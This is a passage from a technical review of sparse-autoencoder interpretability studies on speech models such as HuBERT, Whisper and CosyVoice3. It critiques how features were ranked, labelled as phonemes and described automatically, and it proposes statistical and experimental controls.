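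Another control replaces the trained speech model with an untrained one or with simple acoustic features. *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* compared HuBERT with a copy that had random weights and with a plain spectrogram. Even in the random network, probe scores rose from near chance to high values within the first few convolutional layers, so the probes were partly detecting differences already present in the sound. Likewise, a selective SAE feature is evidence about what a speech model has learned only if an SAE trained on a copy with random weights does not produce equally selective features.

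A researcher who searches a whole dictionary runs thousands of tests. At the usual significance level of 0.05, about 307 of 6,144 meaningless features would pass for any given class. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.000008 here. The invented feature's probability of 1 in 440 is far above that threshold, so it would fail. Aparin and colleagues used the somewhat less strict Holm-Bonferroni correction when they compared 1,000 features from each model with recordings of listeners' brain activity. About 1.5 per cent of the HuBERT features and 1 per cent of the Whisper features passed. The majority-label rule includes no significance test, so a feature that fires on three frames gets a label if two of them share a phoneme.

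Such strict corrections discard many real features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The method gives every feature a synthetic copy, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the label. A classifier receives both, and a feature counts as a discovery if its weight exceeds that of its copy by a sufficient margin. With the limit at 10 per cent, the method selected 129 of 512 features from a small language model as informative about whether a film review was positive.

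Enkhbayar concludes that the other three-quarters are noise or spurious correlations, but the test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The copies are generated as if activations roughly followed a bell curve, but a sparse feature's activations are mostly zero. He also tested only the 512 features with the highest average activation out of 32,768, a filter that would remove detectors of rare sounds first. And his classifier penalises the total size of its weights, so when several features carry the same information, it tends to keep one and drop the others. If an SAE had split affricates among three features, the test might accept one and reject two that were equally selective.

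## Average activation by phonetic class: the HuBERT study on TIMIT

Parra sorted SAE features from HuBERT into selective and polysemantic ones by their average activation for each phonetic class. A few features favour affricates, while others respond to every class, and Parra concluded that the features are only partly monosemantic. The study appeared in December 2025 at a student research workshop of the computational linguistics conference IJCNLP-AACL.

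### The model, the recordings and the dictionary

Parra analysed a fine-tuned HuBERT, although the paper's title refers to self-supervised speech models, which learn from audio alone. Facebook's documentation page, *Hubert-Large-Finetuned*, describes a HuBERT-large further trained on 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks, with a word error rate of 1.9 per cent on clear speech. The model outputs a letter or a blank on each frame. Parra took activations from its last layer, just before that output, so some features may follow spelling instead of sound. For example, a feature that favours affricates might track the letters "ch".

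The activations come from the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of a transformer layer that processes each frame separately. In this model, the MLP expands a vector of 1,024 numbers to 4,096 neurons and then reduces it to 1,024 numbers again. Parra's vectors have 1,024 numbers, which matches the MLP's output. The dictionary therefore has more features (4,096) than inputs, but no more than the MLP has neurons.

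The audio comes from TIMIT, a collection of read American English. TIMIT contains 6,300 recordings, ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, and each recording has a time-aligned phone transcription (Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues, 1993, *DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus CD-ROM*). Parra used the training part, about 4,620 recordings, which gave 762,438 frames, or 4.2 hours at 20 ms per frame.

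Parra chose an SAE with a target of 3 per cent of features active. Its mean squared reconstruction error on test data was 0.48, but Parra does not give the variance of the activations, so the share of the original signal that the features reproduce is unknown. Parra preferred this SAE to two others partly because it had the "best z space representations", where z is the sparse code, but does not say what makes one code better than another. If clear-looking features counted in its favour, this choice made the analysis more likely to find selective features.

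Parra also built a variant, the Q-SAE, which keeps only the strongest features and gives the decoder a small extra vector meant for changing those features. Parra set the Q-SAE aside for the simpler SAE and describes it as still under development, so none of the results below come from it.

Two of the three analyses use TIMIT's labels to compare the results with phonetic classes, although Parra presents the method in the abstract as needing no labelled data. Training the SAE does not require labels.

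### Firing patterns of ten features

Parra ranked the features by activation variance and plotted the top ten. Each plot marks the frames where one feature's activation exceeds its 99th percentile. The marks are sparse and often come in bursts. Parra compares them to neuron spikes and takes them as support for the idea that single features detect phonetic events.

The plots look sparse because the threshold keeps only 1 per cent of the frames for each feature, here 7,624, or fewer if the feature is active on less than 1 per cent. A feature that fired on every frame of speech would look as sparse as an affricate detector. Features are active on an average of 3 per cent of frames, so the plots omit two-thirds of a typical feature's active frames. For a feature that fires on 60 per cent of frames, they omit 98 per cent of its active frames.

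The threshold fixes how many frames remain but not where they fall, so it does not by itself create the bursts. Parra notes that some features fire densely in particular stretches and suggests that these may correspond to phonetic or acoustic units. The bursts are weak evidence of phonetic events, however, because loudness, pitch and a speaker's voice also persist from frame to frame. A vowel lasts about five frames, while one speaker's ten sentences fill about 1,650. TIMIT's folders group recordings by dialect region and then by speaker. If the plotted frames follow that order, a dense stretch hundreds of frames long is more likely to reflect a speaker's voice than a phone.

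Choosing features by variance also favours some kinds of feature over others. A feature that fires at a constant strength $a$ on a share $p$ of frames has variance

$$a^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

For a feature that fires on half of all frames, this is $0.25a^2$. For a perfect detector of a sound that fills 1 per cent of the audio, it is $0.0099a^2$. The detector would have to fire five times as strongly to reach the same rank. The ranking therefore favours features that fire often, which are more likely to be broadly active. The ranking also depends on the lengths of the decoder directions, and Parra mentions no constraint on them.

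Ten features out of 4,096 would be a small sample even if Parra had drawn them at random. If three of ten randomly drawn features were broadly active, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of such features in the whole dictionary would run from 7 to 65 per cent.

### Clusters of frames

Next, Parra grouped the sparse codes with k-means and charted which phonetic categories were most prominent in each cluster. Clusters 22, 40, 42 and 57 were strongly associated with categories such as silence, vowels and stops, while most of the others had flatter profiles. Parra concludes that some of the codes specialise in phonetic events and may act as feature detectors.

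The clusters are groups of frames, not of features. Two frames fall into the same cluster if their full 4,096-number codes are similar. If many features each fire slightly more often on vowels, a cluster can consist almost entirely of vowel frames even though no single feature is selective for vowels. In the invented dictionary, 1,000 features fire slightly more often on affricates in the same way.

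The SAE may not have contributed to the clusters, because HuBERT was itself trained to predict k-means cluster labels. Clustering the original 1,024-number vectors might separate silence, vowels and stops equally well, but Parra does not report that comparison.

### Mean activation in each class

Of the three analyses, only the class means compare individual features with phonetic labels. Parra averaged the activation of each of the highest-variance features over all frames of each class. Features 3233, 385, 2026 and 3623 were more selective for affricates. Others had higher means for stops than for vowels, which Parra attributes to sensitivity to sudden bursts and turbulent noise. Features 1627, 3320 and 170 were active in all classes, and Parra calls them polysemantic.

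Parra then calls the two groups "low-order" features, which carry information about an individual category, and "high-order" features, which are detectors for various categories. Parra gives no numerical criterion for either label. None of the analyses tests whether high-order features combine low-order ones, though the word "order" suggests that they do. A feature can also respond to various categories without being polysemantic. For example, a feature that fires on vowels, nasals and liquids might detect only vocal fold vibration, which all three share.

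TIMIT's labels make the affricate result harder to interpret. The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC, 1990) lists only two affricate symbols, "jh" as in "joke" and "ch" as in "choke", and both cover only the hiss. The closure before the hiss is labeled "dcl" or "tcl", the same symbols used for the closure before an ordinary "d" or "t". If Parra's affricate class consists of "jh" and "ch" alone, it leaves out the closure, which distinguishes an affricate from a fricative.

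When activations are averaged by class, a feature that detects loud hissing could be mistaken for an affricate detector. It would fire on both affricates and on "s", "sh", "z" and "zh", but not on quieter fricatives such as "f" and "th". Its mean would be higher for affricates than for fricatives because the fricative average includes those quieter sounds. Comparing the means for "sh" and "ch" would show whether features 3233, 385, 2026 and 3623 detect loud hissing rather than affricates.

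The treatment of closures also affects the average for stops. Garofolo and colleagues print an example sentence with its labels, "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year". The releases of the "d" and "k" in "dark" and the "g" in "greasy" last 107 ms in total, and the closures before them last 155 ms. If the stop class includes closures, 59 per cent of the duration of these stops is near-silence, and the mean of a feature that fires only on the releases is 59 per cent lower than if closures count as silence. Parra does not describe how the labels map onto the classes.

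Affricates are also short and rare, so their class means come from few frames. In the same sentence, the speaker merges the "d" of "had" with the "y" of "your" into a "jh" that lasts 36 ms, less than two frames, while the "sh" of "she" lasts 148 ms. Every TIMIT speaker reads this sentence, so up to 462 affricates in the training part may come from the same two words. A feature tied to the phrase "had your" would have a high mean for affricates without detecting affricates in general. Recomputing the means without the shared sentences would reveal such a feature.

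Parra does not include a shuffled-label control or a comparison with an untrained network. Parra also does not compute class means for the original 1,024 dimensions, so the study cannot show that SAE features are more selective than the activations they came from.

Parra also states that low-variance features encode subtler phonetic details spread over wider contexts, and interprets this as a hierarchy of phonological information. The study individually examines only high-variance features, so no analysis supports the claim. Some low-variance features may be precise detectors of rare sounds, and others may be dead.

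Parra says the available data heavily constrained the results, and calls for work on other datasets and models, including other languages and dialects. The study covers only one layer, and Parra notes that earlier layers may be more interpretable. Parra also says the full phonetic scope of a feature is hard to interpret without outside labels. A larger study of HuBERT and Whisper by Aparin and colleagues addresses more of these questions.

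### Single properties that cross phonetic classes

Parra infers from the broadly active features that HuBERT spreads phonetic information across its dimensions. This inference requires at least that features 1627, 3320 and 170 be polysemantic, which a high mean activation in every class does not establish. A feature may fire on all classes because it responds to several unrelated properties, because it responds to one property that occurs in all of them, or because the L1 penalty failed to make it sparse.

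A feature could respond to a single property that varies to some extent independently of the phone, such as loudness or the speaker's voice. In this fine-tuned model, it could also respond to whether the model is about to output a letter or a blank for a frame. Any of these features would be monosemantic, but averaging its activation by phonetic class would show it as active in every class.

Sounds in different classes of Parra's chart, which mostly groups sounds by manner of articulation, can also share phonetic properties. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested whether speech models represent such properties as directions. They subtracted the vector for [t] from the vector for [d] and added the vector for [p]. [d] differs from [t] in voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds, so the result should resemble [b]. The test counts as passed if the computed vector is closer to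 real examples of [b] than other phones are on average, but not as close as those examples are to each other. On TIMIT, 94 per cent of 236 sets of four phones passed in the last layer of HuBERT-large, compared with 19 per cent for a standard set of acoustic measurements and none for a spectrogram.

This test is lenient because [d] and [p] each already resemble [b]. Still, the spectrogram's failure indicates that these differences are more regular in HuBERT's representations than in the raw sound. If voicing is a direction in the last layer, an SAE could represent it with a single feature. That feature would fire on vowels, nasals, liquids and glides, and on voiced stops, fricatives and affricates. Its mean activation would be substantial in every class except silence, even though it responded to only one property.

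A feature may also respond to a neighbouring phone. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took only the middle frame of each phone and applied the same kind of analogy to the phones before and after it (*Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*). The analogies also held for the immediate neighbours, particularly in later layers, but less often than for the current phone. The success rate was close to zero for phones two positions away. In HuBERT, the pattern was clear on TIMIT but weaker on recordings of 95 other languages.

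The model needs some way to keep neighbouring phones apart, because a voiced sound before a voiceless one would otherwise look the same as the reverse. Choi and colleagues proposed that it uses a separate set of directions for each position. To test this in the last layer of WavLM, a model similar to HuBERT, they computed one voicing vector for the current phone and another for the previous phone:

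$$v^{0} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{current phone voiced}] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{current phone unvoiced}]$$

$$v^{-1} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{previous phone voiced}] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{previous phone unvoiced}]$$

Here $x$ is the vector of the middle frame of the current phone. They report that the directions for different positions are nearly at right angles to each other. An SAE could therefore learn a feature that means "the previous phone was a nasal". This feature would fire during whatever follows the nasal, often a vowel, a stop or a fricative, so averaging its activation by the class of the current phone would make a precise detector look unselective.

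### Mixing and density that come from the SAE

If a feature responds to unrelated properties, the SAE may have mixed them. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed how this happens by training SAEs on artificial data with 50 known properties, of which an average of 11 were present at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the properties exactly. With an L0 of 5, every feature blended several properties that tended to occur together or to exclude one another. With an L0 of 18, some features were mixtures, but many were still correct.

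An SAE whose L0 is too low mixes properties because mixing improves the reconstruction. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while a dictionary that contained the 50 true directions had an error of 4.88. A low reconstruction error therefore does not show that an SAE is free of mixing.

Parra took the 3 per cent target from work on language models, and the right L0 for a frame of speech is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average similarity between decoder directions:

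$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \lvert\cos(d_i, d_j)\rvert$$

Features that mix in the same properties point in more similar directions, so $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises when the L0 is wrong. In the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0. If Parra's broadly active features disappeared in an SAE trained at the L0 that minimizes $c_{\text{dec}}$, the mixing would have come from the dictionary and not from HuBERT. The method would first need testing on SAEs with an L1 penalty like Parra's, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested BatchTopK and a related design with learned thresholds.

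A feature may also be broad because training failed to make it sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in the language model Gemma 2 2B, defining a feature as dense if it fires on more than 10 per cent of tokens. They removed the directions of the dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense features, although they should have appeared in other directions if they were only a fault of training. When the researchers instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense features, dense features appeared as before.

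Many dense features also came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE feature's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent both ends of a scale. In a speech model, one might fire on loud frames and the other on quiet ones, and both could be active in every phonetic class. The weights of Parra's SAE are enough to check whether features 1627, 3320 and 170 have such partners.

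Sun and colleagues linked some dense features to single properties, such as a token's position in the sentence. They suspect that others are noisy sums of several sparse properties, but their retraining test cannot distinguish such a sum from a single dense property.

### Tests for the competing explanations

The retraining test is the natural way to check whether the L1 penalty failed. A researcher would remove the directions of features 1627, 3320 and 170 from HuBERT's activations, train a new SAE and compare it with one trained after removing three ordinary directions. If equally broad features returned in both SAEs, the training procedure would be the likely cause. If they returned only in the comparison SAE, the breadth would come from HuBERT's activations.

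Reporting how often each feature fires in each class would also help, because the class means do not show this. A failed sparsity penalty could plausibly explain a feature that fires weakly on every frame, but not one that fires strongly on a few frames of each class.

To separate one property from several, a researcher has to vary it while keeping the phone the same. For loudness, the researcher can raise the volume of one word in a recording and run the model again. For neighbouring sounds, recomputing the class means with each frame labelled by the previous or next phone is enough. For voicing, the researcher needs to average activations separately for voiced and voiceless consonants.

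TIMIT's shared sentences can be used to test whether a feature tracks the speaker's voice. All 462 training speakers say "dark" in the same sentence, so the vowel and its neighbouring sounds are nearly constant across the recordings. If a feature tracks voices, its activation on that vowel would differ widely between speakers, and the speakers would rank in roughly the same order on the other sounds in the sentence. The activation of a phonetic feature would instead rise and fall at the same points in the sentence for most speakers.

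A feature is polysemantic if either of two unrelated properties activates it without the other. For example, feature 1627 might fire on nasals from every speaker and also on all sounds from speakers with hoarse voices. If loudness alone predicted its activation equally well in every class, it would be monosemantic, even if it fired on many classes. If no candidate property predicted its activation, it would be unexplained, not polysemantic. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features in their language model.

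## Matching features to phonemes with labels and automatic descriptions

A chart of class means shows how a feature responds to vowels or stops but leaves the feature unnamed. Aparin and colleagues tried to name features by attaching phoneme labels to them and by having other models describe them in words. Their paper appeared in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

### The AudioSAE dictionaries

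Aparin and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each of the 12 encoder layers of HuBERT-base and Whisper-small. They chose 6,144 features and $k = 50$ after trying values of $k$ from 25 to 200 and dictionaries four times as large, which reconstructed the activations about equally well. Unlike Whisper and Parra's fine-tuned HuBERT, their HuBERT was not trained on transcripts, so its features cannot have picked up spelling from text.

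Each SAE was trained on just under 2,800 hours of audio. On average, a training batch was about 40 per cent speech, 45 per cent music and 15 per cent other sounds, so about 1,100 hours were speech. The researchers gave extra weight to the non-speech collections because they wanted features for music and noises too. An SAE of the same size trained on speech alone would have more features available for phones, and might split them more finely.

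The mixture also affects how many features are active on a frame of speech, because BatchTopK fixes only the overall average. The paper does not report separate averages for speech and music.

### Phoneme labels and the any-match score

To match features to phonemes, Aparin and colleagues ran a forced aligner on 1,000 clips from LibriTTS, a collection of English audiobook recordings. They used the majority-label rule, which gives a feature a phoneme's label if that phoneme is being spoken in more than half of the feature's active frames. They scored the labels on 1,000 LibriTTS clips, counting a frame as correct if at least one active feature carried the label of the phoneme being spoken. In the twelfth and last layer, 92 per cent of frames were correct for Whisper and 89 per cent for HuBERT.

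A frame counts as correct if any active feature has the right label. If features labelled "s", "z", "t" and "k" are all active, the frame is correct whichever of those four sounds the speaker is making. The score does not penalise wrong labels, so activating more labelled features can raise it but never lower it. These figures are therefore not equivalent to the accuracy of a phoneme recogniser, which has to choose one answer.

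Random labels show how much this matters. If there are 39 equally likely labels and $n$ labelled features are active on a frame, the chance that at least one label is right is

$$1 - \left(\frac{38}{39}\right)^n$$

Aparin and colleagues do not report how many features received a label or how many labelled features are active on a typical frame, so $n$ is unknown. They also give no chance baseline. The table compares random labels with labels that are each right half the time, assuming independent errors.

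| Labelled features active on a frame | Frames matched by random labels | Frames matched if each label is right half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 50% |
| 4 | 10% | 94% |
| 20 | 41% | over 99% |
| 50 | 73% | over 99% |

If the labels were random, 85 labelled features would have to be active per frame to reach HuBERT's score, and 97 to reach Whisper's. Unless speech activates far more features than the average of 50, chance alone does not explain the results, and at least some of the labels correspond to phonemes.

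The last column is a bigger problem for reading the scores as evidence of selectivity. Three or four active features that each barely meet the majority-label rule would be enough for a score of about 0.9, even though about half of the labels active on each frame would be wrong and nobody could tell from the labels alone which phoneme the speaker was producing. The number of features needed in practice is probably somewhat higher than four, because real errors tend to coincide, for example at phone boundaries.

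The rule even guarantees a fairly high score on the clips used for labelling. Suppose that ten labelled features are active on every frame. The rule requires more than half of their activations to fall on the right phoneme, so a frame has more than five right labels on average. No frame can have more than ten, so more than half of the frames must have at least one. The rule alone therefore puts the score on those clips above 0.5.

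Testing the labels on new clips is harder, because a rarely active feature can get its label by luck, and such a label does no better than chance on other recordings. Aparin and colleagues say they scored a test set, but they do not say whether its clips differ from the 1,000 used to assign the labels. They also mention a threshold above which a feature counts as active, but they do not give its value, and a lower threshold makes more features active and raises the score.

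Silence may raise the score further. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) found that silence, including the closures of stops, fills 22 per cent of the TIMIT training recordings. If LibriTTS had the same share and every silent frame were correct, accuracy on speech sounds would be 90 per cent for Whisper and 86 per cent for HuBERT. Common labels also raise the chance level. If silence made up 22 per cent of both frames and labels, and the other 38 classes were equally common, 20 random labels would include the correct one for 48 per cent of frames instead of 41.

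Baevski and colleagues avoided the any-match problem because their model assigns a single discrete code to each step of audio, so a wrong label would count as an error. They plotted the probability of every phoneme given each code, using 563,000 codes from TIMIT and 39 phoneme classes. Many codes specialised in particular sounds, and many others were specific to silence. However, these codes are not SAE features, and the plot does not provide a score.

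An SAE study could apply a similar constraint by using only the label of the most strongly active feature, or by reporting the share of active labels that are correct. Either measure would also make the two models comparable. Currently, Whisper's three-point lead may mean that its features follow phonemes more closely, or only that more of its labelled features are active on each frame.

Neither correction would show whether phonetic information is localised. Fifty features with the same correct label could each cover a different 2 per cent of a vowel's frames, or all fire throughout the vowel, and the any-match score would be perfect in both cases. Counting the features that share each label and measuring how much of the phoneme each one covers would distinguish these cases.

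### Searching for one feature per label

Aparin and colleagues came closer to testing localisation by looking for individual features that each match a label. They used labels such as whispering, laughter and types of sound, not phonemes, and required an F1 score above 0.5 for a match. The reference set contained 1,000 audio samples of read speech, emotional speech and environmental sounds.

Whispering had a reliable match in layers 1 to 5 of HuBERT, where feature 6106 in layer 4 reached an F1 of 0.6. That score could mean, for example, that a feature activates only on whispering but covers just 43 per cent of it, or that it covers 60 per cent of the whispering and 60 per cent of its activations are on whispering. Both models also had features for laughter, sighs and sneezes. Breathing and animal sounds had no reliable match, and the researchers suggest that the models encode these in a distributed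 way.

But a search can also fail because the SAE splits a concept among several features. If it splits breathing equally among three features, one each for inhaling through the nose, inhaling through the mouth and exhaling, each has perfect precision and a recall of one third. Its F1 is then exactly 0.5, just short of what the search requires. This problem is even more likely for "animal sounds", since a dictionary with excellent features for barking, meowing and birdsong might have none for animals in general.

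Matching can also fail when recordings contain unlabelled examples of a sound. People breathe while they read aloud, so recordings labelled as ordinary speech contain breaths. A feature that detected every breath without error would also fire in these recordings, so its measured precision would be low. Audiobooks are less likely to contain unlabelled laughter.

Aparin and colleagues do not report F1 scores from the same search with phoneme labels. For each phoneme, the best F1 of any single feature would show how well one feature can represent the sound. Comparing it with the best F1 of two or three features together would show whether the SAE has split the sound across features.

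### Vowel features and listeners' brain activity

Another experiment led to phonetic features without starting from labels. Using published recordings of 19 people listening to 15 minutes of audiobooks, Aparin and colleagues looked for features whose activation predicts electrical activity at one point on the scalp. They modelled the signal as

$$r(t) = \sum_{\tau} w(\tau)\,s(t-\tau) + \varepsilon(t)$$

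where $s$ is the feature's activation, $w(\tau)$ is the weight given to its value $\tau$ earlier, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the feature does not explain. If $w$ is clearly different from zero at some delay, brain activity and the feature rise and fall together at that delay. The researchers chose the delays on six minutes of audio and tested them on the other nine.

Only about 25 of the 2,000 features passed, and many of these fire mostly on particular vowels, but not on every instance. They seem to have high precision and low recall, as feature splitting would produce. For example, one feature might cover a vowel before nasals and another the same vowel in stressed syllables. Such features would get phoneme labels under the majority-label rule, but a search by F1 could miss them. The paper gives no numbers for how selective the features are.

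The sampling in this experiment favoured vowels. It drew 1,000 features at random from each model, but only from those that fire at least once a second on average, or on roughly 2 per cent of frames. If affricates fill 1 per cent of the audio, a perfect affricate detector would fire on an average of one frame every two seconds, too rarely to be included. Comparing the features that passed the test with those that failed would also help show whether the passing features favour vowels more than other features that fire this often.

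Loudness may also link these features to brain activity. Vowels are generally louder than consonants, and the slow brain activity that the researchers kept, between 1 and 8 Hz, is known to follow speech volume. A feature for one vowel could therefore predict the signal even if the brain does not respond to that vowel in particular. Adding the recording's volume to the model alongside the feature would test this.

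### Properties missing from a phoneme inventory

Some features have a clear meaning that no phoneme label could express. To find them, Aparin and colleagues cut one-second windows from the spectrogram, each centred on a frame where a feature is active, and averaged them. If the feature always fires at the same kind of moment, the average has a recognisable shape. For feature 3249 in layer 11 of HuBERT, the energy lay to the right of centre, because the feature fires where speech begins. Feature 3081 fires where speech ends, so its energy lay to the left.

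Feature 3249 responds to the start of speech, which can be almost any phoneme. It would therefore probably have no majority label, and a table of phoneme counts would make it look polysemantic. Its average spectrogram shows a single property, because the contrast between quiet and sound remains visible after averaging. Averaging would blur the spectrogram of "ba" more, since speakers differ in pitch and the surrounding sounds vary.

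A person listening to the clips can notice both kinds of property. In *Feature Discovery in Audio Models* (November 2024), Sadov reported results of this kind for Whisper tiny, the smallest Whisper model. In an SAE with 200 features, he found one for "m", one for "th", one for "i" and one for both "ch" and "sh". Feature 17 fired at word boundaries, even where the speaker did not pause.

Most of the features that Sadov examined responded to several similar-sounding phonemes, and he suspected that 200 features were too few to give each relevant property its own. The feature that responded to both "ch" and "sh" may still have a single acoustic meaning, since the two sounds share a hiss. He examined only a handful of features, which he chose by hand and named from their strongest activations, and he didn't check the names against held-out clips. Checking 6,144 features in each of 24 layers this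 way would mean listening to examples of nearly 150,000 features, so researchers want to automate the job.

### Descriptions written by other models

In Aparin and colleagues' automated version, a program joins the frames on which a feature is active and cuts the result into two-second pieces. A captioning model describes each piece, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, merges the captions into one description. This produced plausible names such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping", including for sounds that had no label in the data.

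For a feature that fires on the syllable "ba", the automatic description was "a man is speaking". This is true but far too general, because it also fits most speech on which the feature does not fire. The researchers attribute the problem to the captioning model, which was trained mainly on music and environmental sounds.

The way the program prepares the audio also makes the task harder. At 20 ms per frame, a two-second piece contains 100 frames. If a feature fires on a vowel for five frames at a time, the captioning model receives twenty fragments of different people's speech without the surrounding words. Aparin and colleagues note that the model may interpret such a sequence as a conversation among several speakers. Most of their test audio was speech, so a music feature's weak but frequent activations on speech could bias its description towards speech.

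In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) kept the surrounding sound and checked the feature descriptions on held-out examples. They studied CosyVoice3, a text-to-speech system whose language model reads the text and then produces speech tokens, each representing 40 ms of sound. Text and speech pass through the same layers, so a feature can fire on written words, spoken sounds or both.

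Their SAEs have 16,384 features, with $k = 50$. For each feature, they took the 20 positions with the highest activation and called it an audio feature if at least 80 per cent of these were speech tokens, a text feature if at most 20 per cent were, and a mixed feature otherwise. They then had Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro write a one-sentence description of the feature from its five strongest examples, given as one-second clips, marked passages of text or both.

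To test a description, they gave Gemini a shuffled mix of lower-ranked examples of the feature and examples from other features. Gemini rated each example from 0 to 10 for how well it matched the description. The description's score is the AUC of these ratings (their "AUROC"), where 0.5 is chance. They tested 668 features of each type from layer 20.

| Type of feature | AUROC in layer 20 | Range across the layers tested |
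|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.921 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Audio | 0.653 | 0.65–0.72 |
| Mixed | 0.558 | 0.53–0.69 |

Some audio features had perfect scores on held-out examples, including feature 1225, described as the sound /k/, and feature 1393, described as "ing". Mixed feature 5543, which scored 0.979, tracks the sequence /ohl/, as in "old", in both text and speech. A phoneme count over its speech tokens would split it between a vowel and an "l" and would leave out the text. Its description fits both text and speech, so a feature that fires on two kinds of input can still have one meaning.

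These are chosen examples, and the individual tests appear to be small. Feature 5543 and several others have a balanced accuracy of 0.917, which would result from one mistake among six true examples and none among the false ones. With six true and four false examples, random ratings would separate them perfectly once in 210 attempts, or about three times in 668 features. That is too rare for chance to explain all the perfect scores, but a single perfect score is not strong evidence.

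A perfect score for /k/ also does not show whether the feature distinguishes /k/ from /g/ or /t/. Koriagin and colleagues drew the false examples from other features in general, so the alternatives might have been laughter or a different word. A test of a description's phonetic detail should use similar-sounding false examples, such as the same word with another stop in place of /k/. Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also acknowledge that the same Gemini model writes and scores the descriptions, so a consistent error in recognizing sounds could raise the scores, and they call for human evaluation.

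The CosyVoice3 scores have no baseline from SAEs that have learned less, which even a good average score would need. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on language models, using SAEs in which some components stay random. These scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. In a separate test on artificial data, SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of the true features while explaining 71 per cent of the variance. A feature that can be described is therefore not necessarily one that the speech model uses.

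### The monosemanticity score in AR&D

The monosemanticity score of Faisal and colleagues compares recordings directly, so it does not depend on the wording of a description. With similarity measured by an audio model called CLAP, the score for feature $k$ is

$$m^k = \frac{E_{H} - E_{L}}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}} + \varepsilon}$$

where $E_H$ is the average similarity among the four recordings that represent the feature best, $E_L$ is the same average for the four that represent it least, $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread of the similarities in the two groups, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.2 and the spread is 0.1, the score is 6.

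In Qwen2-Audio, the language model they studied, the highest score was 9.33 for SAE features and 1.14 for the model's original activations. These maximums don't show how a typical feature scores. Chance could explain part of the gap, because an SAE has several times as many features as the model has activations, and so more chances of a high score, and because each average covers only the six pairs among four recordings. But chance doesn't seem to explain all of it, since the highest score was 2.13 when Faisal and colleagues picked the representative recordings at random.

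Their claim that deeper layers have more coherent features is harder to assess because two tables of scores conflict. One gives maximum scores of 9.17, 9.31 and 9.33 for layers 5, 16 and 26. The other gives the same three scores for layer 26 alone, with dictionaries 4, 8 and 16 times as wide as the model's vectors, and gives scores between 6.86 and 7.89 for layers 5 and 16. Layer 26 scores highest in both tables, but by very different margins.

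Faisal and colleagues also asked experts to listen to the representative recordings for 50 features and rate the automatic names from 0 to 5. The names averaged 4.29, compared with 2.13 for names given to the original activations. The CosyVoice3 study has no such human check. However, the 50 features had already ranked among the 5,000 most monosemantic by the score above, and their names describe whole recordings, so the ratings are weak evidence of how the method would handle a single phone or syllable.

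### Causes of a poor label

A description can score low because of the feature, the model that wrote the description or the model that judged it. Suppose a feature fires on /k/ in half of its examples and on laughter in the other half, and Gemini describes it as laughter. A perfect judge gives high ratings to the laughter and the same low rating to everything else. The AUROC is then 0.75, because the /k/ examples do no better than chance. If a feature instead fires only on laughter, but the judge recognises laughter in just half of the clips, the AUROC is also 0.75. Koriagin and colleagues list a feature described as human laughter with this score, and the score alone doesn't show which case applies.

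Clip length also makes phone features harder to judge. A one-second clip of English contains roughly 12 phones, so a phone that accounts for 3 per cent of all phones will appear in about 31 per cent of unrelated speech clips. A judge that could detect whether the phone was present, but not when, would score only 0.85 for a perfect feature with a perfect description. Koriagin and colleagues tell Gemini that the relevant moment is near the middle, but this helps only to the extent that Gemini can locate a sound that lasts a tenth of a second. Text features don't have this problem because the exact word is marked in the passage.

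The gap between 0.921 for text and 0.653 for audio is therefore weak evidence that audio features are more polysemantic. But the perfect scores for /k/ and "ing" indicate that Gemini can recognize some phones, so poor recognition probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Koriagin and colleagues think many mixed features combine several textual and acoustic properties. This may well be true, but the mixed score also depends on Gemini's ability to judge sound.

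A researcher could separate these causes by testing an artificial feature with a known meaning. They could use forced alignment to construct one that is active on every /k/ and nowhere else, then pass its clips through the same description and scoring steps. If it scored 0.65, an average of 0.653 for real audio features would not be evidence of polysemanticity. If it scored 0.95, the real features would be the more likely cause of their low average. A second artificial feature, active on both /k/ and laughter, would show how much polysemanticity lowers the score.

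The choice of categories matters here too. *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues) examined how SAE features in seven audio models, including Whisper, contribute to recognising classes of audio. In CLAP-HTSAT, a model trained to match sounds with text, about eight features on average carried the evidence for a label. In speech models, the evidence was spread over more features, which were also more polysemantic by the study's measure.

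The classes in that study are not phones but categories such as emotions, and a feature that perfectly detects "m" will fire on happy, sad and angry speech alike. It may also help slightly to identify an emotion, if angry speakers pronounce "m" differently. Evidence about emotion can therefore be spread across many features even when the phonetic features are highly selective. Aparin and colleagues did not cover wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM in detail, citing the computation required, so their phoneme scores do not show whether speech models other than HuBERT and Whisper have such features.

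## Keeping, removing and steering features

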